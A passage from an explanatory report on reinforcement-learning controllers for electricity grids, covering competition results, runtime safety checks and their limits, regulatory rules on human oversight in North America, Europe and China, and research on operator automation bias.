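| Zetto and colleagues, 2026 | 14 substations | 98.4% of 28 days | 10.5% | Not enforced |

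Random outages test whether a controller can cope after a line fails. N-1 security is a stronger requirement because the grid must be able to withstand the loss of any single line, including those that don't fail in the test.

One of Zetto and colleagues' experiments suggests that this requirement would reduce performance somewhat. They used a filter based on N-1 security to cut the list of possible actions from 203 to 82, and the controller did worse than with the full list. They attribute this to the loss of unusual layouts that can save the grid in extreme congestion. Grid operators might refuse some of those layouts, so a high survival figure may partly depend on actions they wouldn't allow.

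### Warning a person before failing

The 2021 competition tested whether a controller could predict its own failure. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) expected people to remain in charge of real grids for the foreseeable future, so they wanted a controller that would alert operators in time to help. The controller could raise an alarm for one of three areas of the grid. Each alarm used one point of an "attention budget", which held at most three points and refilled at 1.5 points a day.

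An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout. Later than that, a person would have no time to study the problem, and an earlier alarm would be too vague. The ideal was 35 minutes. The published scores fit the formula

100 × (1 − ((minutes of warning − 35) / 25)²) × area factor

where the area factor is 1 for the right area and 0.67 for a wrong one. (The printed formula leaves out the square.) In one December week the winner gave 45 minutes' warning but named the wrong area, and scored 100 × (1 − 0.16) × 0.67 = 56. A blackout without a valid alarm cost 200 points, and a week without a blackout earned 100. Alarms made up 30% of the total score.

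The two best controllers each completed 16 of the 24 weeks and had blackouts in the other eight. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its blackouts, and the runner-up before four. Judging by the scores, only one of those nine alarms named the right area, which is no better than guessing.

The winner also raised about 0.63 alarms a day, or about 80 over the roughly 132 days that it kept the grid running, and correctly predicted five blackouts. Some of the other alarms may have marked real dangers that the controller dealt with, but a person on shift would still have had to look into them.

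Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) report in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* that the winner raised an alarm when it couldn't find a way to remove an overload. A more elaborate rule doesn't necessarily work much better. Marot and colleagues tried a simple alarm rule on two controllers that both failed in all 24 test runs. The rule gave a successful warning in 14 runs for a controller that did nothing, and in 10 for one that searched for remedies. Adding a simulation of possible line outages raised these to 21 and 13. Failure is easy to predict when the controller does nothing to prevent it, but a capable controller solves the obvious problems, leaving the failures an alarm is least likely to catch.

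### A competition winner as a planning tool

EnliteAI's team later tried its 2022 winner in two roles closer to control room work. For day-ahead planning, *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) adds a setting that lets the user choose between switching and redispatch, and tests it on about 245 simulated days with congestion.

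| Setting | Overload remaining, compared with doing nothing | Switching, compared with switching only | Redispatch, compared with redispatch only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redispatch only | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| Mostly redispatch | 0.48% | 3% | 96% |
| Balanced | 0.39% | 57% | 20% |
| Mostly switching | 0.37% | 85% | 3% |
| Switching only | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

The balanced setting avoids four-fifths of the redispatch but needs more than half the switching. Fuxjäger and colleagues expect smaller savings on a real grid, partly because grid operators would skip switching actions that bring little benefit. They also turned off the opponent for these tests, so no line failed unexpectedly.

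Fuxjäger and colleagues then tested how well switching plans would work if the wind forecast were wrong. They raised or lowered all wind output by 10%, or changed it by 25% in opposite directions in the east and west. More than three-quarters of the actions still reduced congestion. A small share made it much worse than doing nothing, with overloads that the researchers call potentially disastrous. A planner would need to find those few cases before approving the plan, and an average saving would not reveal them.

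In the real-time version, when a line is about to exceed its limit, the controller searches for remedies and produces a ranked list in less than three seconds. The operator can simulate each proposal, check whether the result would be N-1 secure, and confirm one. There is usually plenty of time for this, since Fuxjäger and colleagues say the time available for a remedy ranges from a few minutes to several hours. The prototype ran on Grid2Op, and they consider it far from ready for a real control room.

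### Emergency control

Emergencies can leave much less time. PNNL trained a controller to choose countermeasures after a major disturbance and reported the first results in 2019. In a test environment, the controller reduced the number of customers affected by 20 to 65% and shortened the grid's recovery by an average of 16%, presumably compared with the predefined emergency procedures it was meant to improve on.

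The controller found a countermeasure in milliseconds, but PNNL presented it as decision support, so a person would still have to act on its advice. That might be fast enough in a blackout that unfolds over several minutes, like the one in 2011. If voltage collapses within seconds, the controller would help only in a closed loop, where it acts without waiting for a person. PNNL planned to adapt the method to the western North American grid, with partners including Google and the utility PacifiCorp.

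### A runtime safety check, step by step

Training lowers the reward for dangerous actions, but it can't rule them out in a situation the controller has never met. Engineers can therefore add a runtime safety check, a fixed test that each proposed action must pass before it takes effect. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, published in April, trains a policy on reward alone and leaves safety to such a check. The check accepts an action only if

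highest predicted value of (line flow / line limit) ≤ 1

In the first section's example, losing line B leaves line A carrying 550 megawatts, above its limit of 500. Suppose a third line, C, carries 230 megawatts and has a limit of 300.

1. The policy proposes opening a busbar coupler, which would move 100 megawatts from A to C.
2. The check simulates the grid one step ahead. A would fall to 450 megawatts, or 90% of its limit, but C would rise to 330, or 110%.
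3. Since 110% is too high, the check blocks the action.
4. The check looks through a short list of prepared actions for the safe one that differs least from the proposal. Opening a different coupler would move only 60 megawatts, leaving A at 98% and C at 97%. That action goes ahead instead.

Malik also describes a simpler fallback, in which the controller does nothing after the check blocks an action. This is safe only if the grid is already safe. In this example, doing nothing would leave A at 110% until automatic equipment disconnected it.

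#### Did the check work?

Malik tested the method on the 14-substation grid with a forced line outage and a maximum of 200 steps, or just under 17 hours. Without the check, an ordinary policy lasted 50 steps on average, and line loading peaked at 121%. With the check, it lasted 158 steps, and the check blocked about 24 actions per run. A hierarchical policy, which chooses broad switching goals and leaves the details to a lower layer, completed all 200 steps with the check. Its peak loading was 85%, and the check blocked one action in every four runs.

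The ordinary policy still reached a peak of 114% with the check, although Malik calls the line limits hard constraints that hold however poor the policy is. This is probably because the outage itself overloaded a line and the fallback couldn't relieve it. A check can block actions that would make things worse, but there may be no good action to take instead.

The other results are less informative. On a larger grid of 59 lines, every version completed the 200 steps, even those without a check. Under ordinary conditions on the small grid, the unchecked policy lasted only 164 steps. Doing nothing on the same grid lasted an average of 647 steps in tests by Fabrizio and colleagues and 847 in tests by Zetto and colleagues. The test days differed, but the gap suggests that Malik's policy caused some of the trouble that the check then prevented.

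### What the check cannot catch

A safety check can approve an unsafe action if its model of the grid is wrong. For example, if the model has the wrong electrical properties for a line, the second coupler might move 80 megawatts instead of the predicted 60. C would then carry 310 megawatts, which is above its limit.

A policy may tolerate such errors better than a check does. *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was co-written by engineers from ISO New England, the grid operator for the north-eastern corner of the United States, but reports only simulated tests. The team trained voltage controllers on models with errors of up to 20% in the impedance of every line, then tested them on accurate models. The controllers still corrected the voltages, usually in one step, though the errors could increase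 the power lost in the lines. A policy can succeed with a rough estimate of which way to move the voltage, but a check has to predict whether a flow will be above or below an exact limit.

Bad measurements have the same effect as a bad model. If C carries 250 megawatts when its meter shows 230, moving another 60 overloads it. In *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026) gave the same fixed control rule three versions of customers' demand on a simplified grid of 36 substations. The rule kept the grid running for an average of 1,337 steps with an uncorrected forecast, 2,261 with a forecast corrected by noisy measurements, and 2,540 with the true figures. The correction had reduced the typical error for each load only from 7.1 to 5.7 megawatts.

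Learned controllers in the same study were less sensitive to forecast errors. When Hu and colleagues made demand more erratic than it had been in training, the controllers completed 45 of 50 runs with the uncorrected forecast, 48 with the corrected one and 49 with the true demand.

Some harm also appears too late for a one-step simulation to predict. In another of Hu and colleagues' tests, a rule given perfect information about demand lasted an average of 2,106 of 3,000 steps, because it didn't take the battery's charge into account. A second rule, which also moved the battery back towards half full, completed every run. A check of the next five minutes would have revealed little wrong with the first rule until the battery was nearly empty or full.

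A check that simulates only one step ahead can also block a good remedy. If generators need 15 minutes to relieve line A, a simulation of the next five minutes still shows an overload, and the check rejects the redispatch that would have ended it. Malik suggests simulating several steps, but a longer simulation depends more heavily on forecasts.

Malik's check also tests only the flows expected in the next step, so it doesn't enforce N-1 security. With both lines in service, line A is at 80% and passes, even though losing line B would overload it. A grid operator could repeat the simulation for each single-line outage. On a grid with 186 lines, that means 187 calculations per proposal, which is manageable for a few proposals but slow for thousands.

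### What simulators leave out

Grid2Op gives controllers complete and correct data, which real control rooms don't have. A controller trained only on this data can't learn to act cautiously when a reading may be faulty.

The simulator represents maintenance as a timetable of lines that are out of service. It does not model the crews working on them, and a power flow calculation would show nothing wrong if a controller reconnected a line too early. Protecting crews would require a separate rule that prevents the controller from operating equipment under maintenance.

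Switching wears out equipment. Grid2Op limits how often a controller can act on the same equipment, but a reward based on survival gives the controller no reason to avoid unnecessary switching within that limit. Shi and colleagues found such unnecessary switching in a controller for 17 transformers that adjust voltage in steps. Without a reward for leaving equipment alone, it moved all 17 in 2,605 of 10,000 test cases. With such a reward, it made fewer adjustments and still kept voltages under control.

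Real grids also change, as companies build new lines and take old ones out of service. To test a controller on unfamiliar networks, Shi and colleagues used ISO New England's own model, simplified from about 21,000 nodes to 1,200. They trained the controller with 20 chosen outages of one or two lines, then tested it with ten new ones. It corrected every voltage problem in a single step. This is better than Thayer and Overbye's result with random outages on a tiny network, but ten outages are a small sample of those possible on a grid with 3,400 lines and transformers.

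Grid2Op calculates steady power flows at five-minute steps, so it can't show what happens between them, such as generators falling out of step or frequency dropping within seconds of a fault. A switching action could look safe in the simulator and still disturb a real grid while it takes effect.

Grid2Op also omits neighbouring networks, except as connections at the edge of the grid, and it doesn't simulate their operators. A topology action near a border can push power onto another operator's lines. In reality, that operator may be switching its own lines at the same moment, or may telephone to ask for the action to be reversed.

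## What do regulators require of the people in charge?

The main rules for grid operators in North America and Europe do not forbid a closed-loop learned controller. They require trained people on shift and hold the company responsible for what its equipment does, which makes such a controller expensive to introduce. The firmest advice to keep a person in charge is not legally binding and comes from NERC's 2024 white paper and *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with other US agencies and their counterparts in six countries.

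| Rule | Legal force | Effect on a closed-loop learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| NERC's reliability and security standards | Binding | Allowed, but costly to introduce and update |
| NERC's 2024 white paper | Advice | A person should have the final input |
| New York's order on utilities' use of AI | Binding | Allowed, but the utility must disclose it |
| CISA's principles | Voluntary | Companies should limit it |
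| EU AI Act | Binding, with the relevant duties starting in December 2027 | Allowed under human oversight, but costly if it counts as high-risk |
| EU system operation guideline | Binding | Not mentioned, though staffing and coordination duties apply |
| Guidance from Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator | Advice | Oversight should match the risk |
| China's AI policy for energy | Encouragement and pilots | No general ban |

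### Who may give an order

NERC has more than 100 reliability standards, none of which it wrote for machine learning systems. More than 1,800 registered organisations have to keep evidence that they comply, and a violation can cost over $1 million a day in the United States.

NERC's *Transmission Operations* (standard TOP-001-6) requires a transmission operator to keep its area reliable "via its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions". NERC's *Reliability Coordination* gives reliability coordinators the same choice between acting directly and instructing others. Both standards place the duty on the organisation, so if a learned controller's bad decision causes a violation, the grid operator can't shift responsibility to the software or its vendor.

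What a learned controller could do alone depends partly on whether it is acting or instructing. NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel. If a controller relieved a line by opening a busbar coupler in the grid operator's own substation, that would probably count as the company's own action, as an automatic transformer adjustment does.

A wind farm must obey an Operating Instruction unless it physically can't, or unless obeying would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. But if a machine learning controller placed a call requesting 100 megawatts less output, the request arguably wouldn't be an Operating Instruction, because no person issued it. NERC's communications standard also treats a spoken instruction as a conversation between two people, in which the recipient repeats the instruction and the issuer confirms it. A synthetic voice,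 like the one Qihang uses for calls in Jiaxing, would fit poorly into that procedure.

None of this prevents automatic redispatch. Automatic generation control already sends signals to power plants whose owners have agreed to follow them. A grid operator could make similar agreements for a learned controller, with a limit on how much it may change each plant's output. Topology actions would need fewer agreements, because the grid operator often controls the switches itself.

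### Certified people on every shift

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* (PER-003-2) requires transmission operators, reliability coordinators and the organisations that balance supply and demand to put certified people in every real-time position "responsible for control of the Bulk Electric System" (roughly, the high-voltage grid). To show compliance, a company needs a list of these positions, the certificates of the people who fill them, and work schedules or logs showing who was on shift.

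A program can't hold a NERC system operator certificate, because NERC defines a system operator as an individual. The certification standard therefore requires a certified person in the control room, but it doesn't require that person to approve each action. One person could supervise a controller that makes hundreds of adjustments in a shift and still satisfy the standard.

NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* (PER-005-2) requires each company to list its own real-time tasks that affect reliability and build a training programme around them. When a company adds or changes a task, it has six months to verify that everyone assigned to the task can do it. Supervising a learned controller and taking over when it fails would probably both be new tasks. If a control room had 40 people and each needed two days of training and assessment, the change would take 80 working days of staff time, not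 counting the trainers' time.

Regulators don't automatically see how well this training works. In a filing about these standards' paperwork, FERC says that companies keep the training records themselves and that NERC, its regional bodies and FERC can ask to see them. Outsiders therefore can't use the records to find out which companies already train staff to supervise learned systems.

System operators in the control room also have some authority over their tools. *Transmission Operations* requires the company to let them approve planned outages and maintenance of control and monitoring equipment. If a vendor wanted to update a learned controller during a storm, the operator on shift could refuse. This authority covers the timing of maintenance, but the operator would need separate authority to reject the controller's actions.

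### A check every 30 minutes

A transmission operator must carry out a Real-time Assessment at least every 30 minutes, evaluating the network's present condition and what would happen after possible outages, such as the loss of line B. NERC's compliance guidance gives examples of how to do this when the usual contingency software fails or the whole energy management system is unavailable.

The requirement makes a learned controller harder to use in two ways. First, the controller may act more often than the network is assessed. A controller that acts every five minutes could make six changes between two assessments, leaving the last assessment out of date. Many control rooms run their contingency software far more often than the rule requires, but a grid operator would still want a new check before or after each action.

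The other difficulty is that a controller must keep the grid ready for the next failure as well as running now. The competition controllers in Grid2Op didn't have to maintain N-1 security. If a controller like these ignored the overload that would follow the loss of line B, the assessment would reveal the problem, and people in the control room would have to correct it by undoing the fast controller's work.

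The company also has to know whether the assessment uses good data. NERC's *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* requires reliability coordinators to set criteria for data quality, show the system operator how the data measures up, and have a procedure for dealing with problems. A similar standard applies to transmission operators. Neither standard requires a learned controller to stop when a reading is doubtful, but a company would find it hard to defend a controller that kept acting on data the company's own display had marked as bad.

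These rules depend on people still being able to run the grid when software fails. They don't prohibit a company from handing over most routine switching to software, but the company would have to keep its staff practised at work they seldom did, which is expensive.

### How security rules treat retraining

NERC's cyber security standards, known as CIP, affect learned controllers more directly. They apply to computers whose failure or misuse could harm the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. They may not cover a tool that suggests tomorrow's switching plan, since people have hours to notice a mistake. They would almost certainly cover the same program if its output went straight to the switches. Software can therefore come under much stricter rules when it moves from advice to control, even if its code stays the same.

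The CIP standard on configuration changes requires companies to authorise and document software changes on covered computers in the more important control centres. At the most important centres, staff must also test a change before making it, to check that it doesn't weaken the security controls. This test covers access, open network ports and similar matters, so a retrained policy could pass it and still choose worse switching actions than the old one.

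It is unclear whether a new set of trained weights counts as new software, but a cautious compliance department would probably assume it does. In that case, a controller retrained twice a week, like the one in Jiangsu, would need 104 authorisations a year, while one retrained each quarter would need four. A grid operator could reduce the burden by updating the controller less often, but the controller might then fall behind changes in the network. If the controller counted as a remedial action scheme, the company would also face the separate design review.

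### What NERC recommends

NERC has been more enthusiastic about AI than you might expect from its standards. In April 2024 it answered a request from the US Department of Energy with *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which gave its preliminary view that AI could improve the control of voltage, stability, power flow and frequency. NERC also suggested that AI could adapt protection equipment settings, which people now change, and let less experienced control room operators do the work of senior ones.

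These comments don't show that NERC supports closed-loop control. The list of uses mixes analysis with control and doesn't mention who would approve an action. NERC also compiled it from publicly available material, including a 2016 slide presentation and some AI-generated text, so it is better evidence of interest than of a worked-out policy. The proposal about less experienced staff is also awkward, because someone who depends on a tool to do a senior colleague's job may struggle to recognise when the tool is wrong.

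NERC's white paper, published seven months later, was more specific. It allows for active control but recommends that the control room operator have "the final input". NERC can't fine a company for ignoring this advice.

The phrase is open to some interpretation. A person who must approve each action clearly has the final input. A person who has ten minutes to veto an action might also have it, if they are watching and have time to run a simulation. A controller that acts alone within limits would be hard to reconcile with the advice, unless setting the limits counts as the person's input.

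### New York asks its utilities what they use

NERC's standards generally don't cover local distribution networks, where a controller like the one in Xinchang would operate. In the United States, state regulators mainly oversee those networks. On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into how electricity, gas and water utilities use AI. The commission is concerned that this use creates new risks for critical infrastructure, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026).

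According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the order gave each utility 60 days, until about 16 November, to file a complete inventory of its uses of AI and disclose its "policies, procedures, and protocols". The commission plans to compare these procedures with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. Its concerns include invented answers, bias, cyber attacks, configuration errors and "functional brittleness", meaning that a system may fail when conditions change.

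The order is binding, but it doesn't require a utility to remove any system or put a person in charge of one. A utility with a closed-loop learned controller could keep running it as long as it filed the required information. The burden is mostly paperwork and scrutiny, though the commission could impose stricter rules after reading the filings.

According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), utilities will have to report twice a year and state what kind of model they use, such as conventional machine learning or generative AI. Repeated reports could show a tool moving from advice to control, which a single inventory could not, but only if utilities describe what each tool may do without approval. An entry that reads only "voltage management, machine learning" could refer to a forecast on a screen or to a program that switches capacitors.

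The order defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, given objectives set by people. Read literally, that might include a protective relay, which makes a decision about a real line for a purpose that an engineer chose. Utilities presumably won't list every relay, since the question about the type of model suggests that the order is meant for systems that learn, but someone will still have to decide which systems to list.

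Utilities have so far described using AI for tasks far removed from closed-loop control. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, mentioned customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early. National Grid uses AI to look for spare capacity for large new customers. It told The News International that it would provide the inventory, and pointed to its existing policies on customer data and regulatory compliance. Neither company described a rule on who may approve a switching action that AI proposes.

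The inquiry also leaves out the New York Independent System Operator, which runs the state's wholesale market and directs its high-voltage grid but answers mainly to FERC. The inventories will therefore contain more information about local networks than about the transmission system.

### The advice from security agencies

CISA's principles are the most detailed official advice on giving AI control of physical equipment. They cover operational technology, the computers and devices that run industrial processes, in all critical infrastructure. The principles recommend that companies limit AI's active control of such equipment "without a human in the loop", for reasons of safety and latency (the delay before a system responds).

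The first reason is easier to understand than the second. The agencies warn that when AI influences control directly, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". The second reason, latency, justifies keeping a slow AI system out of a fast control process, but adding a person makes the process slower still. For emergencies that unfold in seconds, a fixed automatic device, which grid operators already use, would be the sensible response to latency.

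The agencies advise limiting active control but do not oppose all of it. They note that some modern local controllers already run small trained models for tasks such as balancing loads and maintaining a safe state. They are much firmer about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". If a language model wrote the switching sequence for a line on which a crew was working, then under this advice someone or something other than a language model would have to decide whether the sequence was safe.

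#### Falling back to simpler equipment

CISA recommends that every process using AI have a way to revert to traditional automation or manual control. Companies should decide in advance which results would trigger that change, and staff should be able to disable the AI features.

For a topology controller, the rule might work as follows.

1. The controller predicts that opening a coupler will lower the flow on line A from 550 to 490 megawatts after an outage of B.
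2. An independent power flow program recalculates the result and gets 520.
3. The difference of 30 megawatts exceeds a limit of 20 that engineers set earlier.
4. The controller loses its permission to act, the coupler stays closed, and the control room receives an alarm.
5. A control room operator arranges redispatch instead.

This fallback works only if the operator still has time for step 5. Reverting to manual control five minutes before a line trips would be little help if generators need 15 minutes to respond. The agencies also warn that people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, so a company has to practise the fallback as well as write it down.

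They recommend that a company test the AI first on equipment set aside for testing, then on more realistic systems that include physical hardware, and only then in production. They also recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of ordinary machines and users, so that engineers can tell after an event whether the AI, a fixed program or a person opened a particular breaker.

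#### False alarms and one-way data

Companies should also compare how often a system raises false alarms with how often real problems occur. Suppose a tool checks a substation every five minutes and a real problem is present in one check out of 1,000. The tool catches every real problem but also raises an alarm in 1% of normal checks. In 10,000 checks, or about five weeks, it would find 10 real problems and raise about 100 false alarms. An operator would have to reject about ten proposals for each one needed, even though the tool was right 99% of the time.

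Another recommendation conflicts more directly with closed-loop control. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system lasting access back in. This prevents an attacker who takes over the AI from reaching the switches, but it also prevents the AI from sending commands. To use the AI as a controller, a grid operator would have to place it inside the protected network or open a path for its commands. An AI system that only advises could stay outside, with a person relaying its proposals.

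The agencies acknowledge that most international technical standards for AI concern ordinary business computing, that AI may not meet the safety standards for industrial equipment, and that it is an open question whether methods for explaining AI decisions are good enough for this work. They also advise companies to consider whether an established tool would meet the need before buying AI. TenneT's choice of a search program for GridOptions fits that advice.

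CISA states that all of these actions are voluntary, but they could still influence what regulators expect. If the New York commission used this kind of guidance to judge whether a utility's procedures were adequate, a utility that didn't follow it would have to explain why.

### When the EU treats grid software as high-risk

The EU AI Act covers human oversight in more detail than the NERC standards do, but its strictest duties don't apply to every tool in a control room. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI used as a "safety component" in managing and operating the electricity supply. A safety component either performs a safety function or could endanger people or property if it fails. According to the Act's preamble, such components directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the system to function.

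It takes some judgement to apply this to grid software.

- A demand forecast would probably fall outside the definition, since its errors pass through several other programs and people before they affect equipment.
- GridOptions might not count as AI at all. The European Commission's guidelines exclude some well-established optimisation methods, and the tool searches for plans without learning from data.
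- A trained policy that opens busbar couplers to prevent overloads would probably be a safety component.
- A controller that adjusts voltages to reduce losses is harder to classify. Its purpose is to save money, but a bad set point could damage equipment.

A component counts as a safety component only if the system can function without it, so a grid operator might argue that a controller has become too central to running the network to qualify. Regulators would have good reason to resist this argument, because the controller's failure would then do more harm than before.

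The Act also exempts some listed systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and pose no significant risk. A program that collects information for a control room operator is more likely to qualify than one that sends commands. Under both the Act and NERC's security rules, the legal burden tends to increase with the software's authority.

#### What Article 14 demands

Article 14 requires designers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people who supervise a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves strangely and interpret its output. They must be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the system's decisions and stop it in a safe state.

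The EU AI Act's human oversight requirement is compatible with a closed loop. The Act calls for oversight that matches the system's risks and degree of autonomy, and it requires two people to confirm a result only for certain kinds of biometric identification. Article 14 does not require anyone to approve each topology action. A company could let a controller act alone at three substations if a trained person could follow what it was doing, override it and shut it down.

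That ability could be difficult to provide in practice. A person can order the controller to close a coupler that it has just opened, but the equipment may need a cooldown period first. Stopping the controller doesn't necessarily make the grid safe, either. If a line is already at 110% of its rated capacity, pressing stop leaves it overloaded, so the fallback has to include a way to remove the overload.

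A company that uses a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority. A grid operator that builds a controller for its own use also takes on the developer's duties, such as managing risks, writing technical documentation and keeping logs. It must assess the controller's compliance before using it, but doesn't need an outside assessor for this category. Breaking these rules can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

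The Act allows some retraining without a new assessment. A substantial modification requires one, but changes that the developer planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. A grid operator could therefore specify in advance how often it would retrain a controller, on what data and with what tests. It would need to describe the limits of those changes well enough for the original assessment to remain meaningful.

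These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category. Systems already in use by the starting date are generally exempt until someone changes their design significantly, which gives companies an incentive to deploy a controller early and then leave it unchanged. If the network changes every year, that may be riskier than updating the controller.

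### Europe's rules for running the grid

The EU's system operation guideline, a binding regulation from 2017, applies to transmission operators whatever software they use. It requires each operator to train the employees who run the grid in real time and to certify them before they work unsupervised in a control room. A certificate normally lasts no more than five years. Like NERC's rules on credentials, the guideline ensures that qualified people are present but doesn't specify which decisions they must make.

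The guideline also requires each transmission operator to design, prepare and activate remedial actions when the network exceeds its security limits or is about to. The operator should choose effective and economical actions, consider what could go wrong with them, and activate them as close to real time as the situation allows. That last criterion could favour a learned controller, because if it can find a switching action in seconds, the operator can wait longer and avoid acting on a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

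Borders make automatic action harder. Before a transmission operator takes an action that affects its neighbours, it has to assess the effects with them. A controller couldn't do this each time it opened a coupler near the border, so the companies would have to agree beforehand on a set of permitted actions, or limit the controller to substations whose switching has little effect abroad.

In Britain, Ofgem published guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector in 2025. It covers governance, risk and staff competence, and aims to keep AI use safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. The guidance adds no new legal duties, but Ofgem expects companies to match human oversight to the risk. A network company could use it to justify letting a controller take a small, reversible action without human approval, but would still be responsible under its licence if the action cut off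 customers.

### China's pilots

Chinese policy encourages energy companies to try AI. In 2025 the National Energy Administration and the country's main planning agency issued opinions on combining AI with energy. The targets for 2027 include at least five specialised large models in wide use, ten or more demonstration projects and about 100 typical uses. These adoption targets don't give a program legal authority to operate the grid.

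The National Energy Administration's notice of 14 May 2026 extended the policy with a first list of 51 "high-value" uses of AI. Its example is software that generates and evaluates plans for the grid, a task far removed from operating switches. The administration invited energy companies to open such uses to technology suppliers and apply for pilot projects. Each provincial energy authority or central state company could recommend up to ten projects by 30 July.

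The notice requires applicants to be registered in mainland China, have adequate finances and technical ability, and have no bad record on quality, safety or social responsibility. These conditions don't address whether a dispatcher must confirm a command. The administration put detailed guides for each use in its online application system, where a rule for a particular pilot would be more likely to appear.

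Binding law on dispatch is much older. The State Council's 1993 regulation on grid dispatch prohibits anyone from operating equipment under a dispatch centre's control without permission from the dispatcher on duty, except in emergencies that threaten people or equipment. This could be an obstacle for an outside supplier whose program sends its own commands. The regulation less clearly restricts software the dispatch centre runs itself, since Chinese grid companies already use automatic generation control and self-healing distribution lines. A dispatcher who switches on a controller at the start of a shift may have given permission for what it does later.

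That uncertainty matters for the Xinchang pilot, where State Grid Zhejiang could have complied with the regulation by having a dispatcher confirm each command or by obtaining general permission beforehand. The uncertainty also fits Gao Hongchao's point that the law can't assign responsibility for an AI tool's errors. A rule that names the dispatcher as the person who gives permission makes it easy to blame the dispatcher, even if the program left no time to check.

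### What companies write for themselves

Regulators leave much of the decision about who may approve an action that AI proposes to the grid operators, few of which publish rules on it. ERCOT describes machine learning as support that gives its control room operators recommendations and helps them decide faster. This description of its intended use doesn't cover who may accept a recommendation or when a second person has to agree.

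PJM's manual comes closer to a rule because it names the dispatcher as the person who chooses among the dispatch program's solutions. Like the arrangements for GridOptions at TenneT and for outage requests in California, it ties the person's authority to a particular tool and task, so that authority would not automatically extend to a learned controller with access to the same equipment.

A company could write a more useful rule by treating approval of the controller's changes like approval of other switching work. For example, a certified operator might approve a change at one substation after a successful N-1 check, while a change at two or more would also need the shift supervisor's approval. The controller could act alone only on named capacitors, at most four times a day, and never on equipment that a crew had reserved. An auditor could check the control room's logs against such a rule,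 but not against a promise to keep a human in the loop.

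## Do control room operators really check what the machine proposes?

The few researchers who have watched control room operators at work found that they do check what their tools tell them. It is much less clear how often they would catch a bad proposal from a tool that is nearly always right, and grid studies that measure this are hard to find. Experiments in other fields suggest that people miss many such errors. The limited evidence from grids shows more of the opposite problem, in which operators distrust a tool and may miss out on its good advice.

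### How approval turns into a habit

NERC's 2024 white paper recommends that a person have the final input, but it also explains how this safeguard can weaken. After a tool has given good advice day after day, operators may start approving its proposals without really checking them. If a situation then arises that the tool can't handle, an operator who has stopped following events has to take over just when the grid is hardest to run.

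Even conscientious operators can stop checking proposals. Suppose a tool makes ten proposals a shift and one in 200 is wrong. Someone who works 150 shifts a year sees 1,500 proposals, including seven or eight wrong ones. At five minutes per check, that person spends 125 hours a year on checking, or nearly 17 hours for each error. In about half of all months no proposal is wrong, so a colleague who skipped every check would get the same results.

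Psychologists call this habit automation bias. It can lead a person to follow bad advice from the machine, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no alert.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. Some students had only the instruments, which were always correct, while others also had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Students with the computer noticed 59% of the problems it failed to mention, compared with 97% for students without it. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although the instruments contradicted it. Control room operators have far more training than these students and are responsible for the outcome, so they might do better. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt the 53% of respondents who told NERC that they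 would know when a tool was wrong.

The other danger is a loss of situational awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Operators who work out a remedy for an overloaded line themselves know why it is overloaded and which neighbouring lines are close to their limits, but they may know neither if they only approve the machine's proposal.

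Endsley and Kiris studied this loss in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), using a car navigation task in a laboratory. People chose routes with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Those who had left the whole decision to the system understood the situation less well, and people with low awareness took longer to decide after the failure. The loss was smaller for people who had kept part of the decision. *User Experiences and Expectations Towards Automation and Safety* (2022) draws on this research to warn that high levels of automation can leave air traffic controllers out of the loop.

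People may also trust machines most when they are busiest. In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), 54 people worked with a robot in a laboratory, and a heavier mental load increased the trust they both reported and showed in their behaviour. In the easier tasks, trust went with a lower risk of failure, so it wasn't necessarily misplaced. But if control room operators react the same way, they would check a proposal least carefully during an emergency.

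### An expert and a neural network at PNNL

PNNL has used a replica of a control room to test how an expert responds to a neural network's advice. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes the pilot, in which one participant solved seven problems on a simulated 118-node grid, both with and without a tool called ACAT. In each problem, losing a line or transformer would push equipment beyond its limits. ACAT, which PNNL also developed, proposed remedies on a large screen, and the participant was free to ignore them.

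The researchers recorded the participant's heartbeat and actions, and used questionnaires to measure trust and workload. They also scored how much the participant changed the grid and how far equipment remained outside its limits, with lower scores being better for both.

| Problem | Seconds taken, without and with ACAT | Changes made, without and with | Violations left, without and with |
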